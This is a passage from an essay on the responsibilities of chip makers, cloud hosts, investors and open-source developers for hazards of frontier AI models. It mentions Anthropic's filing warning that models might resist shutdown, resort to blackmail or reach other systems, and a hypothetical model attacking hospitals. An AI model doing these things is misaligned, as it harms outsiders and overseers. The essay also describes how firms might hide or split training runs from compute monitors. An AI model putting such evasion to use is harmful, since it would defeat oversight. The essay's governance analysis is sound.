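A chip maker's most useful information is how many processors it delivers to each buyer. If Nvidia told a regulator the buyer, date and number of processors for each large delivery, the regulator would be more likely to catch a firm that understated the size of its training run, as the one in the hospital example did. Publishing these details immediately would reveal customers' plans to their rivals, so the public might get only totals, or get the details some months later.

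These reports would show how much computing power a firm had, but not whether its model was dangerous. The regulator would also need to ask cloud companies who was renting their machines. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, relies mainly on Amazon's and Google's chips, so reports from Nvidia alone would miss much of what it does. A reporting rule would have to cover every company that designs AI chips, including those that design them for their own use.

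Nvidia could also disclose what its engineers and software can observe inside a customer's data centre, and what its contracts as a guarantor or investor entitle it to see. This would reveal little about any particular customer, and it would help outsiders judge whether Nvidia cannot learn more about its customers' models or has chosen not to ask.

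## Cloud providers: Microsoft and Amazon

Once Nvidia has delivered its processors, the buyer can run them largely without Nvidia. A cloud provider, or host, keeps the machines and rents out their use. Its contribution to a training run therefore lasts as long as the run does, often for months, and it can withdraw that contribution on any day. During the run it maintains the hardware and keeps the records it needs for maintenance and billing, but it has promised not to look at what the customer keeps on the machines.

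### The two hosting arrangements

Microsoft was once OpenAI's only host. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The companies revised their deal again in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner, but OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud, including Amazon's. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* reports that OpenAI's products still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot or will not support what they need.

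Amazon has been Anthropic's main training partner since November 2024. In October 2025 it announced that Anthropic was using Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly half a million of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Anthropic also relies heavily on Google's chips.

Neither training firm depends on a single host, but neither could replace one quickly, because few companies have hundreds of thousands of suitable chips idle. The terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in April cover money, licences and sales. Outsiders can't tell from them whether Microsoft may inspect a training run, or on what grounds it may stop one.

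### What a host can infer about a training run

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what hosts can see, based on hosts' privacy policies, technical research and six interviews with commercial providers.

| Kind of record | Does the host have it? | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Who is renting |
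| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes | The most computing a run could have used |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Often | The same, more precisely |
| Code, training data and settings | No | What the model is learning |

A host can estimate a customer's total computing by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reached and the time they ran. If a customer runs 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% of top speed for 60 days, it uses about 10²⁶ operations, the level at which President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report a training run. The total is only an upper limit on the size of any one run, because the customer may have trained several smaller models or spent part of the time running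 an existing model for its users.

A host can look for large training runs by their pattern of use. In such a run, thousands of chips stay steadily busy, exchange data with one another in regular ways and have little contact with the outside world. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the best classifiers were about 95% accurate, but they had been tested mostly on jobs that researchers ran themselves. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

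A customer might also disguise its work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that nobody had yet systematically tested classifiers for detecting training against deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari then did so in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), using only routine readings such as a chip's power draw and temperature. Their classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. They used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on 50,000.

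These methods also depend on the host being honest. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a power meter that an inspector could attach to the building's supply without trusting anyone inside. Training alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second, which makes the power use pulse. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. Nobody has yet tested it on measurements from a real data centre of this kind.

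A firm can also hide a training run by splitting it between hosts. Heim and colleagues were fairly unworried about this, because a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting threshold were just above today's models, a firm would need more than ten hosts to stay below it at each one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less reassuring, because newer training methods need less communication between sites, which makes splitting easier. Hosts could detect splitting by pooling their figures, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends. A firm may also split its work between hosts for ordinary business reasons, so Microsoft's records could understate the size of an OpenAI model even if OpenAI hid nothing.

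A host couldn't learn from any of this whether a model can break into a hospital's network. Heim and colleagues concluded that a host can't check what data a customer used, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code or data. Special chips that certify facts about a computing job while keeping its contents secret might eventually make such checks possible.

Outgoing traffic is a partial exception. Hosts measure the data that leaves a cluster and can often see where it goes. In the hospital example, the host's logs would have recorded the test's connections to strangers' computers, but the host would have recognised these as a danger only if it knew the test was meant to be sealed.

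### Customer identification and SB 1047

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud hosts and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would also have had to report to the department if they knew that a foreign customer's use could result in a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that the proposal implemented a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and Biden's executive order on AI. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, and officials could infer it from wilful blindness.

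i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal's scope was incoherent and that it ignored which companies have access to customer information. The larger gap for present purposes was that Microsoft and Amazon would have had nothing to report about OpenAI and Anthropic, because both are American. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic developers for this reason.

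California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed later in 2024, would have covered domestic customers. It applied to anyone operating a computing cluster above a certain size. Before a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to identify the customer, establish why it wanted the machines, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state's attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down all the machines the customer was using to train or run models. The bill did not require the operator to find out whether a model was dangerous.

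Both attempts failed. The AGORA database of AI laws, in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the federal rule as proposed but never enacted, and the Trump administration repealed Biden's order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost. The state laws that followed, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, moved the duties back to the firms that train models. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, these laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

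Customer checks returned in November 2026, this time for export control. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence where a data centre, anywhere in the world, provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chip suppliers must ask about a foreign data centre's customers, and if the data centre won't answer, the law presumes that the suppliers know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

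So governments are willing to make companies find out who is using rented chips. But this rule depends on the customer's nationality, and an American firm could train a very dangerous model for itself without triggering it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that hosts report each customer's total computing to the Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year. This proposal is also meant for export control, but it would be more useful here. If the reports covered American customers, they would help a regulator catch a firm that understated its training run, as a chip maker's delivery records would.

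### Whether the power to stop a run makes a host a creator

The argument for counting a cloud provider as a creator is that it helps make the model every day and chooses to continue when it could stop.

But the electricity company also supplies something the training run needs throughout, and it could stop the run by cutting off the supply. If that ability made a supplier a creator, the electricity company would be a creator of the model's hazards. Hardly anyone would say that it is, or that it ought to investigate them.

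A host knows more about its customer than an electricity company does, and it sometimes tailors what it supplies. Amazon designed the chips in Project Rainier and built the cluster with Anthropic's work in mind. But it tailored them to training large models efficiently, not to any hazard the models might pose. The host also can't examine the model. So a host that only supplies computing for training seems to be someone able to prevent harm rather than a creator of the hazard.

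Even so, a cloud host has heavier obligations than a passer-by. It can act by withdrawing its own machines, whereas a health inspector who closes a laboratory interferes with somebody else's property and needs legal authority. If the host learns of a grave danger and keeps providing the machines, it is knowingly helping. Suppose Amazon's staff found good evidence that a customer's model was attacking outsiders and that the customer was hiding it. If the attacks continued, telling someone would not be enough, and Amazon ought to suspend the machines involved.

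This power is also limited. Heim and colleagues found that hosts can easily close an account, but can't pick out one dangerous model without seeing the customer's code or data. Closing OpenAI's whole account would cut off people who use its existing products. Stopping a training run also doesn't destroy what the model has learned, because firms save copies during training and can resume elsewhere.

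There is also some danger of abuse. Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models, so they could use a false alarm to delay a competitor. They also own shares in the firms they host, which gives them a reason to ignore a real alarm. Heim and colleagues warn that closely linked hosts and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude in false reports, and they recommend extra outside scrutiny. A host should therefore have to show its evidence to a regulator if it suspends a run on safety grounds, or if it receives a credible warning and lets the run continue.

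### Privacy and the cost of monitoring

Cloud providers generally promise not to look at customers' data unless they must to keep the machines working or to comply with the law. Hospitals and banks rent computers on that understanding. A general duty to inspect customers' data would break that promise to every customer in order to monitor a handful of AI firms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) records the objection that customer checks conflict with privacy law.

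The privacy objection is weaker for frontier training. Very few customers rent machines on that scale, and they are companies, whose business information has less protection under privacy law than an individual's personal data. A company's total computing use reveals little about anyone else. Cloud providers already collect these figures for billing, so adding them up for their ten largest customers would cost almost nothing compared with a training run.

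Inspecting customers' code or data would be expensive, because the host would need staff who could understand it. It would also give thieves another way to reach a very valuable model. And a government could compel the host to use its access. Heim and colleagues report that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

It seems reasonable to expect a host to review the records it already has on its largest customers and ask questions when something looks wrong, without inspecting the customers' content. This is slightly more than a knower's duty, since the host has to read its own logs. The host has a full creator's duty only where it created the hazard. If Azure had promised OpenAI a sealed network for testing and left it open, Microsoft would be in the same position as Irregular.

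### When the host sells the finished model

Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to models on their own platforms. Cobbe and colleagues noted in 2023 that both offered other companies' models alongside their own, usually with few checks on who the customers were or what they intended. Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Azure.

When a host sells a model, most of the excuses it had during training no longer apply. It can test the model before putting it on sale, as any customer could afterwards. It can withdraw one model without closing anybody's account. It also chooses to expose people to the model, and many of them deal only with the host. According to The Decoder, the April terms ended Microsoft's payments to OpenAI of 20% of the revenue from selling OpenAI's models through Azure. It would be odd for Microsoft to keep that money and treat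 the models' dangers as entirely OpenAI's responsibility.

The host may even see hazards that the training firm can't. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, the companies whose models it offers can't access customers' prompts or the models' answers. If criminals used Claude through Bedrock to attack hospitals, Amazon would be better placed than Anthropic to notice. It wouldn't need to read everyone's conversations to do so. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes an automated filter that keeps and inspects records only when it detects particular kinds of misuse.

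A host that sells a model therefore owes a creator's duty for what it adds and for the exposure it causes. If Microsoft connects a model to a customer's email, it has to investigate what the model might do there, because OpenAI never tested that combination. The firm that trained the model should still do most of the investigating of its underlying abilities, but the host should see the results before selling the model and test enough to know whether they are believable.

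Microsoft should also pass on what it finds. Now that OpenAI can sell through any cloud, a warning from Microsoft to its own customers would not reach people using the same model through Amazon. Microsoft would have to tell OpenAI and, if OpenAI did nothing, the other hosts as well.

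## Investors: Dow Chemical and the backers of OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft, Amazon and Google own parts of the AI firms whose models they host. Ownership gives them a share of the profits and perhaps some inside information. But a shareholder ordinarily risks only what it invested and is not legally liable for what the company sells. In 1998 the Nevada Supreme Court considered a less simple case, in which the shareholder had also done some of the safety research on the company's products.

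### Dow Chemical's silicone tests

As Justice Rose recounted in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum* (1998), Dow Chemical and Corning Incorporated founded Dow Corning in 1943 to develop uses for silicones. Each owned half of the company and held four of its ten board seats, later five of fifteen. Dow Corning had no toxicology laboratory until 1968, and for decades it sent every silicone compound it made to Dow Chemical for testing. In 1948 a Dow Chemical toxicologist co-wrote an article that described commercial silicones as inert.

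Some later results were less reassuring. In a 1956 study with a Dow Chemical co-author, a silicone fluid spread to all the major organs of the test animals, including the brain. In 1970 a Dow Chemical pathologist found that a fluid Dow Corning later used in breast implants also spread to rats' major organs, and that some of the females had lighter brains. Neither result reached doctors or other scientists.

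Charlotte Mahlum received two Dow Corning implants in 1985. One ruptured in 1993, and her surgeon could not remove all the gel. She had seizures and gradually lost control of her muscles, which her medical experts blamed on the silicone. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy before the trial, so she and her husband pursued their case against Dow Chemical alone. The jury awarded them about $4.15 million in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

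Rose, writing for the majority, upheld only one of the four claims the jury had accepted. He acknowledged that scientists disagreed about whether implants caused such illnesses, but held that the jury was entitled to believe the Mahlums' experts.

Rose rejected the claim that Dow Chemical had fraudulently concealed the dangers. In Nevada, silence is fraud only if the silent party had a duty to speak, and that duty requires some relationship with the person who wasn't told, such as a sale. Dow Chemical had never dealt with Charlotte Mahlum. The Mahlums argued that the company knew far more about silicone than any patient could, but Rose replied that knowing more did not create a duty to a stranger.

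Rose also rejected the claims that Dow Chemical had joined or assisted a fraud by Dow Corning. The Mahlums pointed to the board seats, the tests and a Dow Chemical subsidiary that sold the implants abroad, but Rose found no evidence there that Dow Chemical had agreed to deceive patients or had knowingly helped to do so. The punitive damages depended on the fraud claims, so they were thrown out too.

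The surviving claim was for negligent undertaking. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* applies to someone who performs a service for another and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. He is liable for physical harm caused by his failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk, if he had taken over a duty the other party owed, or if somebody relied on his work. Because the duty comes from doing the work, Dow Chemical could owe it to a patient it had never met. Dow Chemical objected that it had never undertaken to test breast implants, but Rose thought it enough that the company had undertaken to test the fluid and could foresee that careless testing might hurt people.

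Ownership was still somewhat relevant, since Rose listed the half share and the board seats, along with Dow Chemical's expertise and the tests themselves, as evidence of how much the company had undertaken. But the claim seems unlikely to have survived without the tests, and an owner of the other half that had never tested anything would probably have escaped liability. In his partial dissent in *Dow Chemical Co. v. Mahlum*, Maupin, joined by one other justice, would have rejected this claim as well. He stressed that Dow Corning had always kept a separate corporate identity, and that the Mahlums had given up trying to hold Dow Chemical liable simply as its owner. The majority therefore never had to decide whether a half share could be enough for liability.

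Dow Chemical was liable because it had tested silicones, and it might have owed nothing if it had only collected dividends. An investor's lawyer could reasonably conclude that the legally safest course is to stay out of safety work. The jury found Dow Chemical negligent, so an investor that tests carefully has much less to fear. But because the rule applies only to investors who volunteer for safety work, it will always discourage some of them from doing it.

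Under the ruling on concealment, the law also requires less of those who know about a danger than they morally owe. If the 1970 results gave Dow Chemical reason to think the fluid was dangerous inside the body, it ought to have told doctors, even if it had never sold them anything. It could easily have done so the same way its toxicologist had told them in 1948 that silicones were inert.

### Funds, venture firms and strategic backers

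Most AI investors are much less involved than Dow Chemical was. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, shows that most of them have little say. Buyers on the stock market get Class A shares with one vote each, but Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), if the founders can't agree, their share votes in proportion to everyone else's, so ordinary shareholders could conceivably settle a deadlock. Otherwise, a fund that holds Class A shares for pensioners has almost no influence and knows only what the public knows about Claude.

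A venture firm may get a seat on the board. Spark Capital led a $450 million investment in Anthropic in May 2023 and gained board representation through one of its partners, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. A director reads board papers, can question managers and takes part in decisions, though she must normally keep what she learns confidential, perhaps even from her own firm. If a board voted to release a model despite a serious warning, its members would be in much the same position as the leather-spray directors who decided against a recall. A venture partner on that board would share the training firm's duty because of her vote, however many shares her firm held.

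Strategic backers are companies that invest in a firm partly to benefit their other business with it. After the share sale, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its loan notes into shares, but it has chosen not to waive a cap on its ownership. Both companies hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no votes, so on most questions Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders have less formal say than anyone holding one Class A share.

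Investors have more influence through their contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets under a rule that lets a company omit terms it keeps private and does not consider material. Revenue targets are ordinary in business, and there is no public evidence that Google used them to hurry a release. But a firm that must reach a target to get its money has a reason to release models sooner. An investor that insisted on the target while knowing the firm's safety staff wanted a delay would bear some responsibility for the early release.

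The exhibits also include an investors' rights agreement. Such agreements usually entitle large investors in a private company to accounts and budgets, which help them judge what the company is worth. Those rights usually end when the company goes public. A right to see safety test results would normally have to come from another contract, and Anthropic has a commercial reason not to grant that right. It warned in its prospectus that the big cloud providers compete with it through their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

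Microsoft is closer to Dow Chemical's position than Amazon or Google is. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, which later funding rounds may have reduced. More importantly, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models gives it the means to examine them, and it employs people who know how. None of that amounts to an undertaking. But if Microsoft tested a model for OpenAI, and OpenAI relied on the results in deciding to release it, Microsoft would have acted much as Dow Chemical did. It would then owe a duty to test carefully and to report what it found, regardless of the size of its stake.

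### Investors who learn of a danger

In the hospital example, the company disclosed the rushed release to its investors in a board paper, but the hospitals still knew nothing about it. Disclosure to investors helps the people at risk only if someone passes the information on.

Investors have little reason to publicize bad news about a company they back, because it lowers the value of their shares. Confidentiality agreements often forbid them to repeat it. Investors also can't lawfully trade on important unpublished information, so a large fund may prefer not to receive any. When investors do report to the public, they mostly report on their own finances. Asianet Newsable estimates, for example, that Amazon gains or loses about $1.9 billion whenever Anthropic's share price moves by a dollar. If break-ins at hospitals caused the price to collapse, Amazon would have to tell its shareholders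 about the loss but might say little about the break-ins.

The investors who read the board paper had a duty to act on what they knew. They could have started by asking the directors to delay the release. If the directors refused and the danger to hospitals was serious, the investors should have told a regulator. A confidentiality agreement is a poor excuse for leaving strangers in danger, and the investors could have warned a regulator without publishing anything.

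### Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's confidential draft

By late November 2026 Anthropic had published a prospectus and OpenAI had not. Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) declared it effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic's share-price announcement (2026). OpenAI submitted a confidential draft to the SEC in May and disclosed this in June because it expected the news to leak, as Bonifacic reported in *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out selling shares to the public before 2027. According to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*, a company can keep its registration statement confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. The SEC's staff can therefore read OpenAI's account of its own risks long before the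 public can.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, devoted 38 pages to them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down, resort to blackmail or get into other companies' systems. It now uses its models to help build their successors, so a flaw might be passed on in ways that are hard to detect, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic could not guarantee that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict.

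These are remarkable things for a company to put in a document meant to sell its shares. The filing is also more dependable than a blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement. Yet thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger. The length of the list of risks is also weak evidence of candour. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a great many risks. A warning also protects the company if the share price later falls, so the company has a reason to include every danger its lawyers can think of.

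### Why the exposed public may learn little from securities law

Securities law exists to protect people who buy shares, so it requires a company to disclose what a reasonable buyer would consider important. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident at any AI company could bring bad publicity and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Shareholders are right to worry about that, but the people harmed in the incident would have other concerns.

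The two interests can differ widely. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. If one of its models caused $1 billion of damage to hospitals and Anthropic had to pay for all of it, the company would lose less than a tenth of one percent of its value. A reasonable buyer might not care. The scandal could still make the incident important to buyers, but then disclosure would depend on how much publicity Anthropic expected.

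As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors have hardly any financial reason to avoid a company over a danger that would wipe out every investment at once, so their interests may do the least to expose the worst hazard. Companies also don't have to disclose how likely their risks are. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that one Anthropic employee had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

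The regulator also tends to focus elsewhere. The Legal 500's article compared the seven drafts Anthropic had sent to the SEC and picked out three points of interest to other companies' lawyers: the founders' control, boasts about growth, and how to read the company's losses. The article inferred that SEC staff had made Anthropic tone down the boasts, such as a claim to "the fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history". This is one lawyer's selection, made before the SEC's letters were public, but it fits an agency whose job is to stop companies from misleading investors about money.

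Even a frank prospectus is too general to serve as a warning. A hospital's computer staff could learn from Anthropic's prospectus that criminals might use AI for cyberattacks, which they presumably knew, but not which weaknesses to repair before a particular release. Anthropic's July report on its three test breaches was far more useful in that respect, and the company published it while still private. The prospectus, which appeared almost three months later, cites the 2026 cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

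### Whether paying for a known hazard makes one its creator

Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November could have read that its products might be catastrophic. One could argue that an investor who buys shares after such a warning has helped to create the danger. Investors also share a firm's profits more directly than most suppliers do. Amazon had put at least $13 billion into Anthropic by October, and at the prices Anthropic was then considering, Amazon's stake was worth roughly ten times that.

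Investors can reply that money is the most replaceable thing a training firm uses. Anthropic sold 956 million shares in its IPO, far more than it had planned, at a price above its target range. *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (WGCU, 2026) reports that the offering, together with private sales to other companies and a few shares sold by the founders, came to more than $107 billion. By 30 June, before the offering, Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion in total and still had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi. One fund's refusal to buy would therefore have made little difference to the company.

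This was much less true a few years earlier. Amazon invested its first $4 billion in 2023, when, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was still competing in OpenAI's shadow. Huang's regret that Anthropic could not get what it needed from ordinary venture capitalists suggests that few others would have invested that much. Even now, capital is limited. OpenAI reportedly hoped to raise at least $30 billion this autumn, then lowered its target to $20 billion, of which it had secured about $11 billion by early November.

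Some of what counts as investment provides no cash. Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, but only as rent for chips that Anthropic leases from it. Another investor's $42 billion would replace Broadcom's only if someone could also supply the chips.

But being replaceable doesn't excuse an investor any more than it excuses a supplier. The stronger objection is that money is even more general than chips. The same dollars can pay for safety research, salaries or a new office, and the buyer of a share has no say in which. The buyer's knowledge is also general. He knows that Anthropic's models might be dangerous, as a buyer of airline shares knows that planes might crash, but he doesn't know of any particular fault. If general knowledge were enough to create a duty to investigate Claude, everyone whose pension fund bought the shares would have that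 duty.

Many shareholders don't supply money to the firm. Anthropic received nothing from the 23.6 million shares its founders sold, and it receives nothing when investors trade its shares with one another. A buyer on the stock market may help keep the price up, which makes it easier for Anthropic to raise more money later, but the contribution is remote.

An investor comes closer to being a creator when it uses its money to direct what the firm does. Suppose a backer paid for a model designed to break into computer networks, or would release its funds only if the firm launched by a certain date and skipped the remaining tests. That backer would have helped to shape the hazard or people's exposure to it, and it should have to find out what it paid for and warn those at risk. A backer that merely knew of the firm's plans and invested anyway would be complicit in any wrong the firm did, but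 it would have few ways to investigate the model.

How easily an investor can be replaced does affect what it can ask for. A fund that asked to see safety reports before buying shares in November would have lost its place to an investor that didn't ask. Amazon could probably have insisted on seeing them in 2023.

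## Open-source researchers: the release of Stable Diffusion

Unlike investors, researchers who give their work away may never hear of the firms that use it, and often have no contract with them. The term "open source" covers three different acts: publishing a method, maintaining software that many projects use, and releasing a trained model's parameters, known as open weights, so that anyone can run or alter the model.

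Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, involved all three. It was first released in 2022 and is far less capable than today's frontier models. People have used it to do harm, including making sexual images of children, but it has not caused a catastrophe. It is useful here because it had several makers, and a lawsuit and a public quarrel left good records of what each did.

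### CompVis, Runway, Stability AI and Hugging Face

The fullest account is in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a judgment on the use of Getty's photographs. Stable Diffusion's method came from CompVis, Björn Ommer's research group at the University of Munich. In December 2021, Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of the New York company Runway, and others published a paper on "latent diffusion". A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits the description. Latent diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computing power than working pixel by pixel, as earlier models did.

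CompVis published code and weights for a model of its own. Stability AI, a British startup, then gave Rombach and a colleague access to a computer cluster it rented from Amazon. Ommer said the extra computing power and training examples had made the model one of the most powerful of its kind. The training images came from LAION-5B, a public index of billions of captioned pictures. In August 2022 CompVis posted versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its GitHub and Hugging Face pages. Stability announced the release and offered version 1.4 through its website, DreamStudio.

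The makers have since disagreed about how much Stability did. Stability AI said in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that Esser and Rombach had led the work, with support from its own team and others. According to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), Ommer later told Forbes that Stability had not known about the project when his group created it. Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder, replied that the company had repeatedly called itself a collaborator. A month later, Brooks (2023) testified to the US Senate for Stability that the company had taken over "the exclusive development" of the model in 2022.

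In court, however, Stability argued that CompVis had released the early versions on GitHub and Hugging Face, and the judge, Joanna Smith, agreed. She found that Stability had funded and taken some part in the development, but that its links to CompVis's pages only directed people to the model. Her ruling settles little about moral responsibility, because Getty had expressly given up any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis, and she held that even commissioning the work would not have made Stability directly liable for infringements of this kind. An appeal was pending when Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* summarised the case.

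### The quarrel over version 1.5

The judge did not rule on version 1.5, which she called "unofficial". Its makers had trained the weights of version 1.2 for a further 595,000 steps, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. In October 2022 Runway published the new weights on Hugging Face, and Stability asked Hugging Face to take them down, calling them a leak of its intellectual property.

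In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face staff member julien-c flagged the model as disputed. He wrote that Hugging Face did not know what agreements Stability and Runway had, and asked both to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, that its makers had released it under an open licence, and that there had been no breach of intellectual property. He thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability then withdrew its request.

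Neither company mentioned in that discussion what people might do with the model. Other users did, and some guessed that Stability had been holding back version 1.5 to make fake pornography of celebrities harder to produce. These users were anonymous and may have been wrong, but version 2.0, which Stability released in November, did make both sexual images and pictures of celebrities harder to produce (Fortune, 2022).

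Helen Nissenbaum complained that software vendors claim ownership of a product while disclaiming responsibility for what it does, and her complaint fits Stability rather well. In June 2022 Mostaque asked a potential backer to support "our cutting edge open image model", and in October the company claimed version 1.5 as its property. When Getty sued, Stability denied having released the earlier versions on those two sites. These positions are legally compatible, since a company can own a model without having published it, but they make it harder to find out whom to ask about the model's dangers.

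### Publishing a method

The five questions about contributors have very different answers for the three acts. The latent diffusion paper described a general method for making images with less computing power. The researchers could not have known in December 2021 what others would train with it, or on which pictures, and they had no control over anyone who read the paper. Someone else might well have found a similar method soon.

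Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch using the same method as the earlier versions, latent diffusion. But it filtered the training images to remove sexual content and changed the component that interprets the user's words, so the new model differed in what it would readily produce. This suggests that the hazard came mainly from the training rather than the method.

Researchers who publish a method have only a knower's duty for models that other people train, unless they tailored the method to a hazard. If they published a paper whose purpose was to explain how to remove the safeguards from a particular model, they would be partly creators of the danger that follows, and they should at least tell the model's developer before they publish.

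### Maintaining general software

A user could run Stable Diffusion at home by downloading it through Diffusers, a software library that Hugging Face maintains. Running it this way also required PyTorch, a free, general toolkit for AI programming, and Nvidia's CUDA software. PyTorch's maintainers contribute to a huge number of models without hearing about most of them, much as an electricity company doesn't know what most of its customers use the power for.

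Counting software maintainers as creators would also make the number of creators absurdly large. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) cites an analysis which found that Caffe, an older AI toolkit, relied on more than 130 other software libraries. If maintainers had to investigate every model that used their work, nobody could safely maintain a library.

Maintainers do have a creator's duty for faults in their own software. Brown describes a flaw in numpy, a widely used library for numerical work, that could crash AI applications built on it. Its maintainers are the right people to look into such a flaw and warn users. They can also do more after publication than researchers who publish a paper, because many users install updates. A maintainer who added a feature specifically for one dangerous model would be responsible for more than faults in the software.

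### Releasing weights

Weights are as tailored as a contribution can be, because they are the model. Whoever releases them can usually run the model first to see what it does, and before the release has complete control over whether outsiders get it.

The people who released Stable Diffusion knew a fair amount about its dangers. CompVis stated in the documentation that the training data contained "adult material", and advised against using the weights in products without further safety mechanisms. Two weeks before the release, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, asked in an online discussion with Stability's staff what would happen if somebody ran the open model without safeguards, generated "horrible things" and called the result Stable Diffusion. He was worried mainly about the brand, and suggested giving the academic version a different name, but his message shows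 that people close to the release expected this kind of misuse.

The claim that someone else would have supplied the model is no better an excuse for Runway than for anyone else, even if anybody who wanted such images could already make them with version 1.4, which was public. The new version also seems to have mattered. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, researchers at Stanford identified Runway's version as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery".

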